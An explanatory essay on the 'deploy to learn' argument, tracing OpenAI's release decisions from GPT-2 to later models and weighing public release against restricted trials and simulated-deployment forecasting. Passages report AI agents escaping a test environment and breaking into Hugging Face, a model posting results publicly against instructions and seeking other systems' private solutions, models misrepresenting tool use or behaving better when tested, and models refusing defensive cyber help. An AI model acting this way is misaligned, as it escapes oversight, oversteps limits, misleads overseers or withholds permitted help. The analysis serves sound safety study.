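# The "deploy to learn" argument: releasing AI products early to find their harms, and what has happened to release thresholds

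## What a release decision is and how public release became a safety argument

The "deploy to learn" argument holds that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems discover the harms their systems do mainly by watching people use them, so releasing systems early and repeatedly makes AI safer. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems step by step and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Some critics accept that developers have to learn from use, but want them to start with a small number of chosen users before releasing a system to the public. Others regard the practice as an experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

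The "deploy to learn" argument changes what a company weighs in a release decision. If safety knowledge comes from public use, holding a system back has a safety downside, and a company that wants to release it for commercial reasons also has a safety reason to do so.

### From the developer's servers to everyone's

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, stored on the developer's computers. The developer decides separately who can use the model and can widen access in stages. At first only the developer's staff have access. The developer may then admit chosen testers, such as outside security researchers, and later a limited set of approved customers. The release is public when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. The weights stay with the developer at every stage. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface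 (API), which lets a customer's own software send text to the model and get text back. The developer can monitor that traffic, limit it, and cut off a user.

The last step is to publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it. After that nobody can recall it.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. In this scheme, how users reach a system is separate from whether the developer screens them. A developer can screen the people who download weights, but Solaiman judged such screening unreliable, because researchers share files within their own circles, and a person who holds the weights can more easily disable the safety filters. Developers may also have little control over when a model's weights become public. Stability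 AI opened a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022 and meant to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version opened.

Staged release means widening access to a single system or family of systems in steps, where each step depends on what the last one showed. People often use the term interchangeably with iterative deployment, which concerns a series of systems released over years. A company could practice iterative deployment without staged release by opening every new model to the whole public on its first day, studying what happened, and building the next model accordingly.

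### Letting a system out and taking it back

The release threshold is the evidence of safety that a developer requires before it gives a system to users. Developers gather most of that evidence through evaluations and red teaming. In an evaluation, they give the model a set of prompts or tasks and score the results, for instance by counting how often it complies with requests that the developer's rules forbid. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the developer's published report on these tests and on the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a developer's written rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before training, use or release. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

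The withdrawal threshold is the amount of known harm at which a developer takes a released product or one of its features offline. The evidence for withdrawal comes largely from post-release monitoring of how people use a system and how it fails. OpenAI, for example, has described using moderation models and its own language models to look for abuse of its products.

There is no reason to expect a developer's threshold for withdrawing a product to match its threshold for launching one. Suppose a developer would refuse to launch a chatbot that it knew gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of ten thousand. If it discovers the same rate a month after launch, it can patch the model, add a warning, or restore an earlier version (a rollback) instead of withdrawing the product. By then, customers have built the product into their work and will complain if it goes. Doing nothing also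 now leaves the system online, whereas before launch it kept the system away from the public. A company can be strict about launching and lax about withdrawing, or the reverse, so evidence of how strict it is about one is poor evidence of how strict it is about the other.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. On familiar topics it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) nonetheless listed ways people might abuse such a model: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. Because of these risks, OpenAI withheld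 the full model and published only a small version with 117 million parameters, a count it later corrected to 124 million.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it hoped to gain time for researchers to discuss publication norms.

Many researchers thought the precaution was silly. Academics called the claimed risk overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for releasing the model because that side had received little thoughtful input so far, but did not claim to know the right answer. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, which had adopted a staged release for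 its own similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

The February announcement had promised only a further public discussion in six months. OpenAI announced its plan for a staged release in May 2019, when it published a model about three times the size of the first and gave the two larger versions to selected partners in AI and security research. It said it had considered how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others would build the same thing, what evidence there was of use and misuse, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

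OpenAI released the next size, with 774 million parameters, in August. By then, four research organisations were studying both that model and the unreleased full one. OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the August model, could still change its plan to publish the full model. In early results from a Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI also estimated that a usable detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, and that existing methods reached the low to middle nineties.

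OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, although detection was still a problem. The company's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for use without other checks. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. Two findings supported release. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had also published larger models in the meantime.

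So in 2019 OpenAI did accept responsibility for justifying each widening of access. It is harder to judge how demanding it was, because its posts named kinds of evidence that might stop the release but not the level at which they would. OpenAI went ahead with the final step while the detection gap remained. GPT-2 also had no withdrawal threshold, since each stage released a different size of model, and a model could not be withdrawn once published.

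### The programming interface and the possibility of withdrawal

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its next and much larger model, and sold access through an API. The API opened on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for invited or approved users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the sale with the company's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse. The first reason OpenAI (2020) gave was that sales would help pay for research. It also said that it could not foresee how people would use the model, and thought it safer to "broaden access over time" than to publish a model when no one could adjust access later.

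This arrangement put the burden of proof on the customer. An application built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before it could go live. OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who its end users were, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI could also end a customer's access later if the use turned out to be harmful, a power it had given up at each stage of the GPT-2 release.

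Within two years, OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., March 2022) reported that the company had done so "after building more confidence in our ability to effectively detect and respond to misuse." Customers had previously needed approval before they could use the API, but OpenAI now justified wider access by evidence that it could catch abusers. The post also made an early and strong version of the deploy-to-learn claim, saying that deployment had taught OpenAI "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about safety and misuse. It still described starting with a small user base and learning at small scale before any larger launch, and it added that other developers and other systems might need a different approach.

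### ChatGPT and the statements of 2023

ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) presented it as the latest step in its iterative deployment. The company said that lessons from earlier releases had shaped the model's safeguards, mainly training on human ratings of its answers, but acknowledged that it would still sometimes respond to harmful instructions. OpenAI asked the public for feedback on problems "that we are not already aware of" and ran a contest with up to $500 in API credits for useful reports.

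A stated purpose of opening ChatGPT to everyone was to find unknown harms. In 2019, OpenAI had instead shared its unreleased models with partners, who looked for harms before the public had access. The number of ChatGPT users seems to have surprised the company. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety functions, did not notice the launch, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million in five days. The betting pool story comes from one employee, but if the account is right, OpenAI ran its largest exercise in learning from the public while expecting only a fraction of the users it got.

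OpenAI made the practice a doctrine in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for deploying weaker systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The aim was to avoid having "one shot to get it right". In April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that learning from real use was therefore a critical component of safety.

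Neither statement recommended release without preparation. OpenAI reported that it had spent more than six months working on the safety of GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it, and it promised to release new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". In the earlier statement, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. It also called for public standards on both thresholds, meaning when to "decide a model is safe to release, or pull a model from production use".

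In 2019 OpenAI waited to learn about its smaller models before releasing larger ones. By the time of GPT-4, it treated what it expected to learn from a release as a reason to release. The GPT-4 system card describes the company's approach as a balance between minimising risk, enabling positive uses and "learning from deployment".

### The restatement of 2025 and Brundage's objection

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new explanation of the company's approach to GPT-2. It contrasts two pictures of how AGI might arrive. In a "discontinuous" world, systems that solve toy problems are abruptly followed by one that changes everything, and developers can only practise for it by treating present systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way. It had since come to believe in a "continuous" world,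 where AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems and developers learn from each system how to handle the next. In such a world, OpenAI argued, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI before leaving the company, objected in public within days. He praised most of the post but rejected its history. In remarks that Nolan reported, he wrote that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for the caution. He also denied that the caution rested on a belief in discontinuous AGI, writing that "None of it" did.

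The documents of 2019 mostly support him. The February announcement justified the decision by citing spam, fakery and abuse that people could attempt with the model as it stood, and it did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. From May onwards, OpenAI waited for evidence from each step before taking the next. There is some support for OpenAI's later account. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a community hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating one. His remark shows that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal for AGI, but not that OpenAI expected AGI to arrive in a single jump.

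Brundage worried more that the new history, by attributing the caution of 2019 to a mistaken theory, would put people who urge caution now at a disadvantage. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies acting on them, "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

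That is his interpretation of the post's overall message (he wrote "It feels as if"), and OpenAI stated no such rule. In the same post, OpenAI refers to deployment criteria in the Preparedness Framework and endorses acting on risks before they have fully developed. It also says that if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed.

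Brundage nevertheless has a point about the order of events. OpenAI began with restricted access to GPT-2's larger versions and to GPT-3, and widened access as it found reasons to. In the 2025 post, the company says it may restrict access to trusted users "in the future", once somebody has shown the risks to be unacceptable. Nolan noticed that the post did not mention staged deployment. OpenAI also took the last step of the GPT-2 release because it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but by then it and its partners had spent nine months looking, while the public had no access to the most capable version.

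## The case for releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI has given its reasons for iterative deployment in several documents, but never as one formal argument. Together they amount to six premises:

1. A developer cannot foresee in the laboratory every way people will use a system or abuse it.
2. Real use shows the developer what its tests missed.
3. Present systems are weak enough that the world can bear their failures.
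4. What a developer learns from one system helps it make the next one safe.
5. Society needs time to adapt, and it adapts by dealing with each new level of capability as it arrives.
6. People lose something when a developer keeps a useful system from them.

A developer who accepts all six should release early, watch what happens, and use what it learns to prepare the next release.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2023 statement on safety that monitoring let it respond to "the real ways people misuse our systems" instead of to theories about misuse. Earlier that year, it had argued that starting with weaker systems would also let people work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low." Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restated the hope that people can prepare better for superintelligence if change is gradual and they have "concrete AIs to think about."

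Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since put more weight on society's need to adapt. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. He added that OpenAI did not mean this as its only safety strategy, because the company also has to make the systems themselves safe.

### Which premises call for public release

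If tests miss some harms, use reveals them, and the lessons carry over to later systems, then a developer has good reason to release its system to some people, but not yet to everyone. OpenAI learned some of its early lessons from pilots with a small number of customers. It had capped the length of the text its models would produce because it feared long misleading articles. According to its 2022 post, a pilot study of long-form writing showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

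OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time. Staff saw failures that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment." If a trial among employees counts as iterative deployment, a person can support iterative deployment and still oppose early public release.

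The premises about adaptation and lost benefits do favour wide access. Teachers can hardly adjust to a tool that only a software company's staff have seen, and a system can't help people who have no access to it. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, added a reason that would hold even if public release taught OpenAI nothing. They think a future with widely shared power is safer than one where a few companies or governments control the most capable AI. In August 2026 Altman wrote that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", as reported in Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026).

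Adaptation doesn't always require access for everyone, though. One of Altman's examples is using models with strong cybersecurity skills to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. For this, the people who maintain the software need access first. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash testing around it. But a licence restricts who may drive, and a manufacturer can crash-test a car before selling it. The comparison fits vetted access at least as well as it fits opening a system to anyone who signs up.

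The premise that present systems are weak is a condition for the other reasons to justify release, not a reason in itself. It is in some tension with the premise about testing, because a developer has to know before release that the worst failure would be bearable, and only tests can establish that. The argument therefore requires tests to be too limited to list a system's failures but good enough to show how bad they could be. Both can be true, since a test might show that a model cannot write a working computer attack even if it does not predict what else people will ask of the model. But the estimate of the worst failure is only as reliable as the testers' skill at drawing out what the model can do.

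By September 2026 OpenAI could no longer claim such a ceiling for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company still planned to release Astra, but said that only a group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In practice, OpenAI judged separately for each capability whether failures were bearable, and gave the public the rest of the model.

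### The arithmetic of rare failures

The premise that tests miss things rests partly on statistics. Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, and call that rate *p*. The chance that one test conversation goes well is 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

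If a failure occurs once in every 100,000 conversations, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has a 9.5 percent chance of seeing it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 tests (roughly 3 divided by the failure rate). A product with 100 million conversations a day reaches 300,000 in a little over four minutes, and the failure occurs about 1,000 times a day.

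Those volumes are realistic. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that ChatGPT had a billion users and that about 300 million people asked it about health each week. If one in 100,000 of them got a dangerous answer, that would be 3,000 people a week.

Passing every test before release also doesn't rule out many failures afterward. A developer that runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about one in 3,300. At 100 million conversations a day, there could still be up to about 30,000 failures daily.

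The same formula shows what a restricted trial could find. Suppose 10,000 invited users each have three conversations a day. The table gives the time until there is a 95 percent chance that a failure has occurred at least once.

| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed | Trial (30,000 a day) | Public product (100 million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 day | 26 seconds |
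| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | nearly 3 years | 7 hours |

The trial is large enough to find the failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. It takes ten days, during which about three people encounter the failure, whereas users of a public product would encounter it about 10,000 times. The developer needs a public release only to find much rarer failures, which matter mainly when each one is severe. The arithmetic therefore strongly supports learning from use, but the case it makes for releasing to everyone at once is much narrower.

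The formula also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, but red teamers try to make theirs more likely to cause failures. If their prompts provoke the failure a hundred times as often as ordinary conversation does, about 3,000 tests are enough. But if no tester creates the circumstances that trigger it, no number of tests will find it.

A thousand failures among 100 million conversations a day are easy to miss. Suppose the developer runs an automatic monitor that catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations. Staff would have to sort through about a million false alarms a day to find the thousand real cases. Public release makes it nearly certain that the failure will happen, but the developer still needs good monitoring to learn from it.

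### What more tests would not fix

Testers work from a list of uses that somebody thought of, so even many more tests would miss some of the ways people end up using a product. Before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI paid about 200 people to try it. Brockman told Stratechery that the trial gave some signs of demand, but that on the whole people did not seem likely to want the product. If the paid testers were a poor guide to demand, they were probably also a poor guide to how people would use ChatGPT.

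Misuse is hard to test for because the people responsible are inventive. OpenAI first focused its defences for GPT-3 and its coding model, Codex, on misleading political content and malicious software, but then found customers promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. The company also found that public test sets often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some used multiple-choice questions, for instance, while users were asking the model to write, so adding more questions of that kind would not have helped.

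Abusers also raise the failure rate. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard can post it online, and a failure that occurred once in 100,000 conversations can quickly become common. Pre-release testers can be just as ingenious, but there are fewer of them, and a determined abuser can keep trying long after testing ends.

Other harms build up over months. If a person slowly comes to depend on a chatbot, each conversation may look harmless, and the harm is visible only across that person's history, which a set of 300,000 separate test conversations doesn't contain. A developer could look for the harm by following a few thousand volunteers for half a year. Releasing the product to the public wouldn't give an answer any sooner, because the harm would still take six months to develop, and by then every user would have been exposed to it. Early release gives the developer time to find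 slow harms only if it keeps the number of users small while it waits.

Effects on institutions are the strongest argument for public release, because no pilot can show what happens to schools when nearly every pupil has a chatbot, or to the news when anyone can produce articles for almost nothing. In one post, OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which can help the person who sells the copy while damaging the wider supply of information. The total volume of text can do this damage even if each text is fine on its own. Wide release creates such effects but doesn't measure them, and OpenAI admitted in the same post that its internal attempts to measure its models' social impact had "often raised more questions than answers."

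### Whether lessons carry over to the next system

Early release can make future systems safer only if the lessons from one model apply to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that they always do. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with small changes each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from what it had deployed before. He was not convinced that the impact would differ little from one system to the next.

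OpenAI partly agrees. In the 2025 post that Trager was discussing, it warned against assuming that current training methods produce well-behaved systems by default, and called insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also said it was working through a "new paradigm" of models that reason step by step before they answer. In 2023, OpenAI predicted that a system able to speed up its own development could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that the final stages could go fast even if the start was slow. By OpenAI's own forecast, lessons from earlier models would therefore transfer least well when mistakes would do the most harm.

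There are early signs of that acceleration. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 and that AI agents now handled much of its internal troubleshooting. However, the same report said that a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. If research does speed up, a developer that keeps to the same release schedule will make a larger change with each release.

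Safety measures can also fail abruptly even when progress looks smooth. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi argued that important "phase changes" can occur between models, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, among the plausible cases so far. He still agreed with iterative deployment for the time being, given proper precautions, but thought it worked well only if developers also used it to decide when to stop. To do that, a developer has to decide in advance what evidence from use would make it hold back the next model.

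How well a lesson carries over from one model to the next probably depends on what it is about. Lessons about people should last, because someone who wants to sell a fake cure with one model will want to do it with the next. Tools can last too. OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to catch banned content in its products, and then used them to filter its models' training data.

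Lessons about how a particular model behaves are less likely to hold for later models. During 2026 OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guidance on how its models should do things in the company, and Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these guides now made Astra perform worse. They had gone out of date within a year, but they were not safeguards, so this is only indirect evidence about safety. The internal trial of the long-running model is more direct evidence, because OpenAI's existing evaluations missed failures in a model that could keep working, and misbehaving, for longer.

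Brockman had suggested a way to avoid large steps two years before Trager raised the problem. In a statement from April 2023 that Willison quoted, he proposed releasing successive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in one training run. Users would then get a series of slightly better systems instead of an occasional big upgrade. This would meet Trager's objection about the size of each change, but it would not give anyone longer to study the results. If a developer released a new checkpoint every week, it would have a week to observe each one before the next came out, and a harm that takes six months to appear would emerge about 25 versions later.

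Holding models back doesn't prevent large, sudden changes either. If a developer keeps two generations of a model to itself and releases the third, the public faces three generations of change at once. Defenders of early release can fairly ask how their critics would avoid that. The critics' best answer is to expand access to each generation gradually, which again leaves open how many users should have access at first.

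### The cost of waiting

Opponents of delay argue that a cautious developer will usually be too cautious, and that its users lose more from the excess caution than they gain. When a released system hurts somebody, there is a victim and perhaps a lawsuit, but the people a delayed system would have helped never find out, and nobody writes a news story about them. A company that responds to complaints will therefore see the harm from releasing a system more clearly than the harm from delaying it.

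In one cybersecurity example from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they were overly cautious and refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman complained more generally to Stratechery that the instinct to "restrict access massively" had made defenders lose time while the technology kept advancing.

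The Hugging Face case shows that caution can leave a victim without help. But the refusals came from models that were already available, so the case is evidence about how strict safeguards should be, and only indirectly about when to release. It also weakens the idea that a developer can keep the public safe just by not releasing a model, since the agents did their damage without a public launch. Brockman conceded that a push on defence a couple of months earlier would have achieved much less, because the models were much less capable then.

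People who cite the harm of delay can also overstate it by counting the whole value of AI. When a developer postpones a new model, its customers keep the old one. The 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week would go on asking them, so they would lose only the difference between the two models' answers. That difference can be large, and a delay can also leave people using a model that behaves less safely. In one cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests where its predecessor refused 59 percent, Fortune reported. But a more capable model can do more damage when it fails to refuse.

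The claim that caution usually does more harm than good is therefore empirical. Economists have built formal models of when delay is worthwhile, but somebody still has to estimate the benefits lost and the harm avoided. GPT-2 is the favourite historical example of caution that achieved nothing, and Altman now calls the worry about releasing it "misplaced", "obviously in retrospect". thezvi objected to that kind of hindsight a year earlier. Nobody knew in 2019 what the model would do in the world, so one harmless outcome can't show that the precaution was a mistake. In thezvi's view, the point of iterative deployment is to find out what a system does while the developer can still turn it off.

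Even where waiting does harm, public release may not be the remedy. Brockman describes defenders as having lost time, and he wants them to have strong cyber models before attackers get similar ones. A developer that released such a model to everyone on the first day would eliminate the defenders' head start.

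## The case for learning under restricted access first

Even if tests miss problems that use reveals, a developer doesn't have to start with a public release. It can learn much of the same information from staff, vetted customers and records of past conversations, while exposing fewer people to failures. On this view, the developer opens a system to everyone only after smaller trials have stopped turning up serious problems. Public release may still reveal others, but there should be fewer left to find, and fewer dangerous ones.

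How far this works depends on what takes the public's place, because each substitute finds some kinds of failure and misses others.

### Keeping the system behind an interface

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described the general approach, in which the developer lets people interact with an AI system without handing it over, so that they can use its safe capabilities while the dangerous ones are not generally available. Shevlane thought this worked best through cloud services, where the developer has more control over use and can better prevent people from modifying the system. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, add that the developer can screen its customers while the world can still use and study the model.

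By that definition, ChatGPT counts as structured access, even though anyone can sign up. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes a release reversible, but it doesn't limit how many people the release reaches. The case for restricted access therefore needs a further rule about who gets access first. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Seger and colleagues, who recommended staged release and gated access for the most capable models. But they were arguing against open-sourcing those models, and a public API already avoids open-sourcing.

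Staged release has a weakness when the stages are different models, as they were for GPT-2. Abusers may ignore the small model because it isn't useful enough to them, in which case its clean record is little evidence that the large one is safe. If the developer instead gives the full model to a thousand people and later to a million, the first group can at least run into the full model's failures.

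The developer also decides when a stage has succeeded, although it stands to gain from moving on to the next. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead and sort users by purpose, such as learning or frontier work.

### Staff as the first users

OpenAI's trial of a long-running model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, shows how much a company can learn from a trial among its own employees. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment, but OpenAI says this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the rules of the public benchmark it was working on and made a public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea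 in their own entries. In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

After pausing access, OpenAI found that a model with better scores on evaluations built from these incidents also behaved more safely in later use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can pause a session for the user to review.

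To test its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. The company gave no rates, and the check was rough because, as it acknowledged, a model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. In the several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

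OpenAI treats the episode as evidence for iterative deployment, but the episode supports giving staff access first at least as well as it supports early release. If OpenAI had released the model to the public first, customers would have run into the same failures before the new monitor existed.

A defender of iterative deployment could answer that the approach has always included small first steps, and OpenAI's earlier posts support this. If so, both camps would start small, but they disagree about how long that step should last and what evidence should justify a wider release.

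### Who is missing from a small trial

Employees were good testers of the long-running model because its failures came from its own persistence, so any long task might reveal them. They are much worse at finding failures that depend on the user. People who work at an AI company know that an experimental model can be wrong, and few of them will rely on it in a mental health crisis or let a child use it unsupervised.

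Internal and external users may not be using the same product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three systematic differences between internal and external use: companies configure the model differently, give it more privileged access, and use it for higher-stakes work. Each version may therefore have failures that the other doesn't.

A trial among vetted customers also can't show how abusers would behave, because developers vet customers to keep abusers out. Red teamers can imitate abusers, but their numbers and time are limited, as in all pre-release testing.

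Small trials also miss rare kinds of people. Suppose one user in 10,000 is vulnerable enough for a careless answer to do serious harm. A random group of 1,000 users has less than a 10 percent chance of including one such person, and running the trial for another year with the same group doesn't raise that chance. The chance may be lower still if the group is made up of software engineers instead of randomly chosen users.

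A developer could invite a random sample of its existing users instead of choosing people it trusts. This would keep the trial small but include a more typical mix of users. Those who accepted would still be self-selected, though, and a trial of a few thousand people wouldn't attract the crowd that shares tricks online once everyone has access.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

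A company with a public product already has a record of what ordinary people ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used that record to test OpenAI's models without exposing users to them. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counted the known kinds. The researchers used the resulting rate to forecast how often the behaviour would occur after release, and could check the forecast later by running the same count on real traffic.

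OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools, across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but it had updated the forecasting method after that model's release. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On forbidden content, the only kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent, little better than chance. The median error was also modest, at a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or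 just under 7.

The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not on the overall score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Many rates had hardly moved, so "no change" was often a good guess. The rates in 11 categories did change substantially, and the method was more accurate in 8 of those. A release decision should depend mainly on the categories that change, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which they will be.

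The audit's largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. The same behaviour is also the best evidence that the audit can find new problems, though it is only one success, on a fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and concluded that it would have exposed the problem before launch. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

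Replayed conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests. Models can often recognise conventional tests, and may behave better than usual in them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5 percent of both the real and the replayed conversations as tests, and correctly labelled nearly all the conventional tests.

The replay can't show what people will ask of a model that does something new, because the questions come from users of the old one. It also produces only one reply, so it can't show what the user does next or whether they grow dependent on the model over months. OpenAI says the rarest behaviour its experiments can detect occurs about once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that rare would still occur 500 times a day in a product that handles 100 million messages daily.

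The method needs conversations from an earlier public release, which supporters of early release might count in their favour, but it doesn't need public use of the new model. It may not need the developer's own logs either. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the forecasting with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from people who received free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to give outside auditors a useful check on ordinary chat. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) as for the rest.

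Agents are hard to simulate because their actions both depend on and change the files and services around them. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems can cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original code and records of past sessions. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. With all these aids, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. Without them, it chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time.

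Companies that build on other developers' models can screen their products in a similar way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that engineers at the digital bank Nubank ran batches of 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes and caught several faults before customers encountered them. The engineers still test with live customers, and they value the simulation for guiding development, not for "perfectly reproducing production".

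### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a replay of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred.

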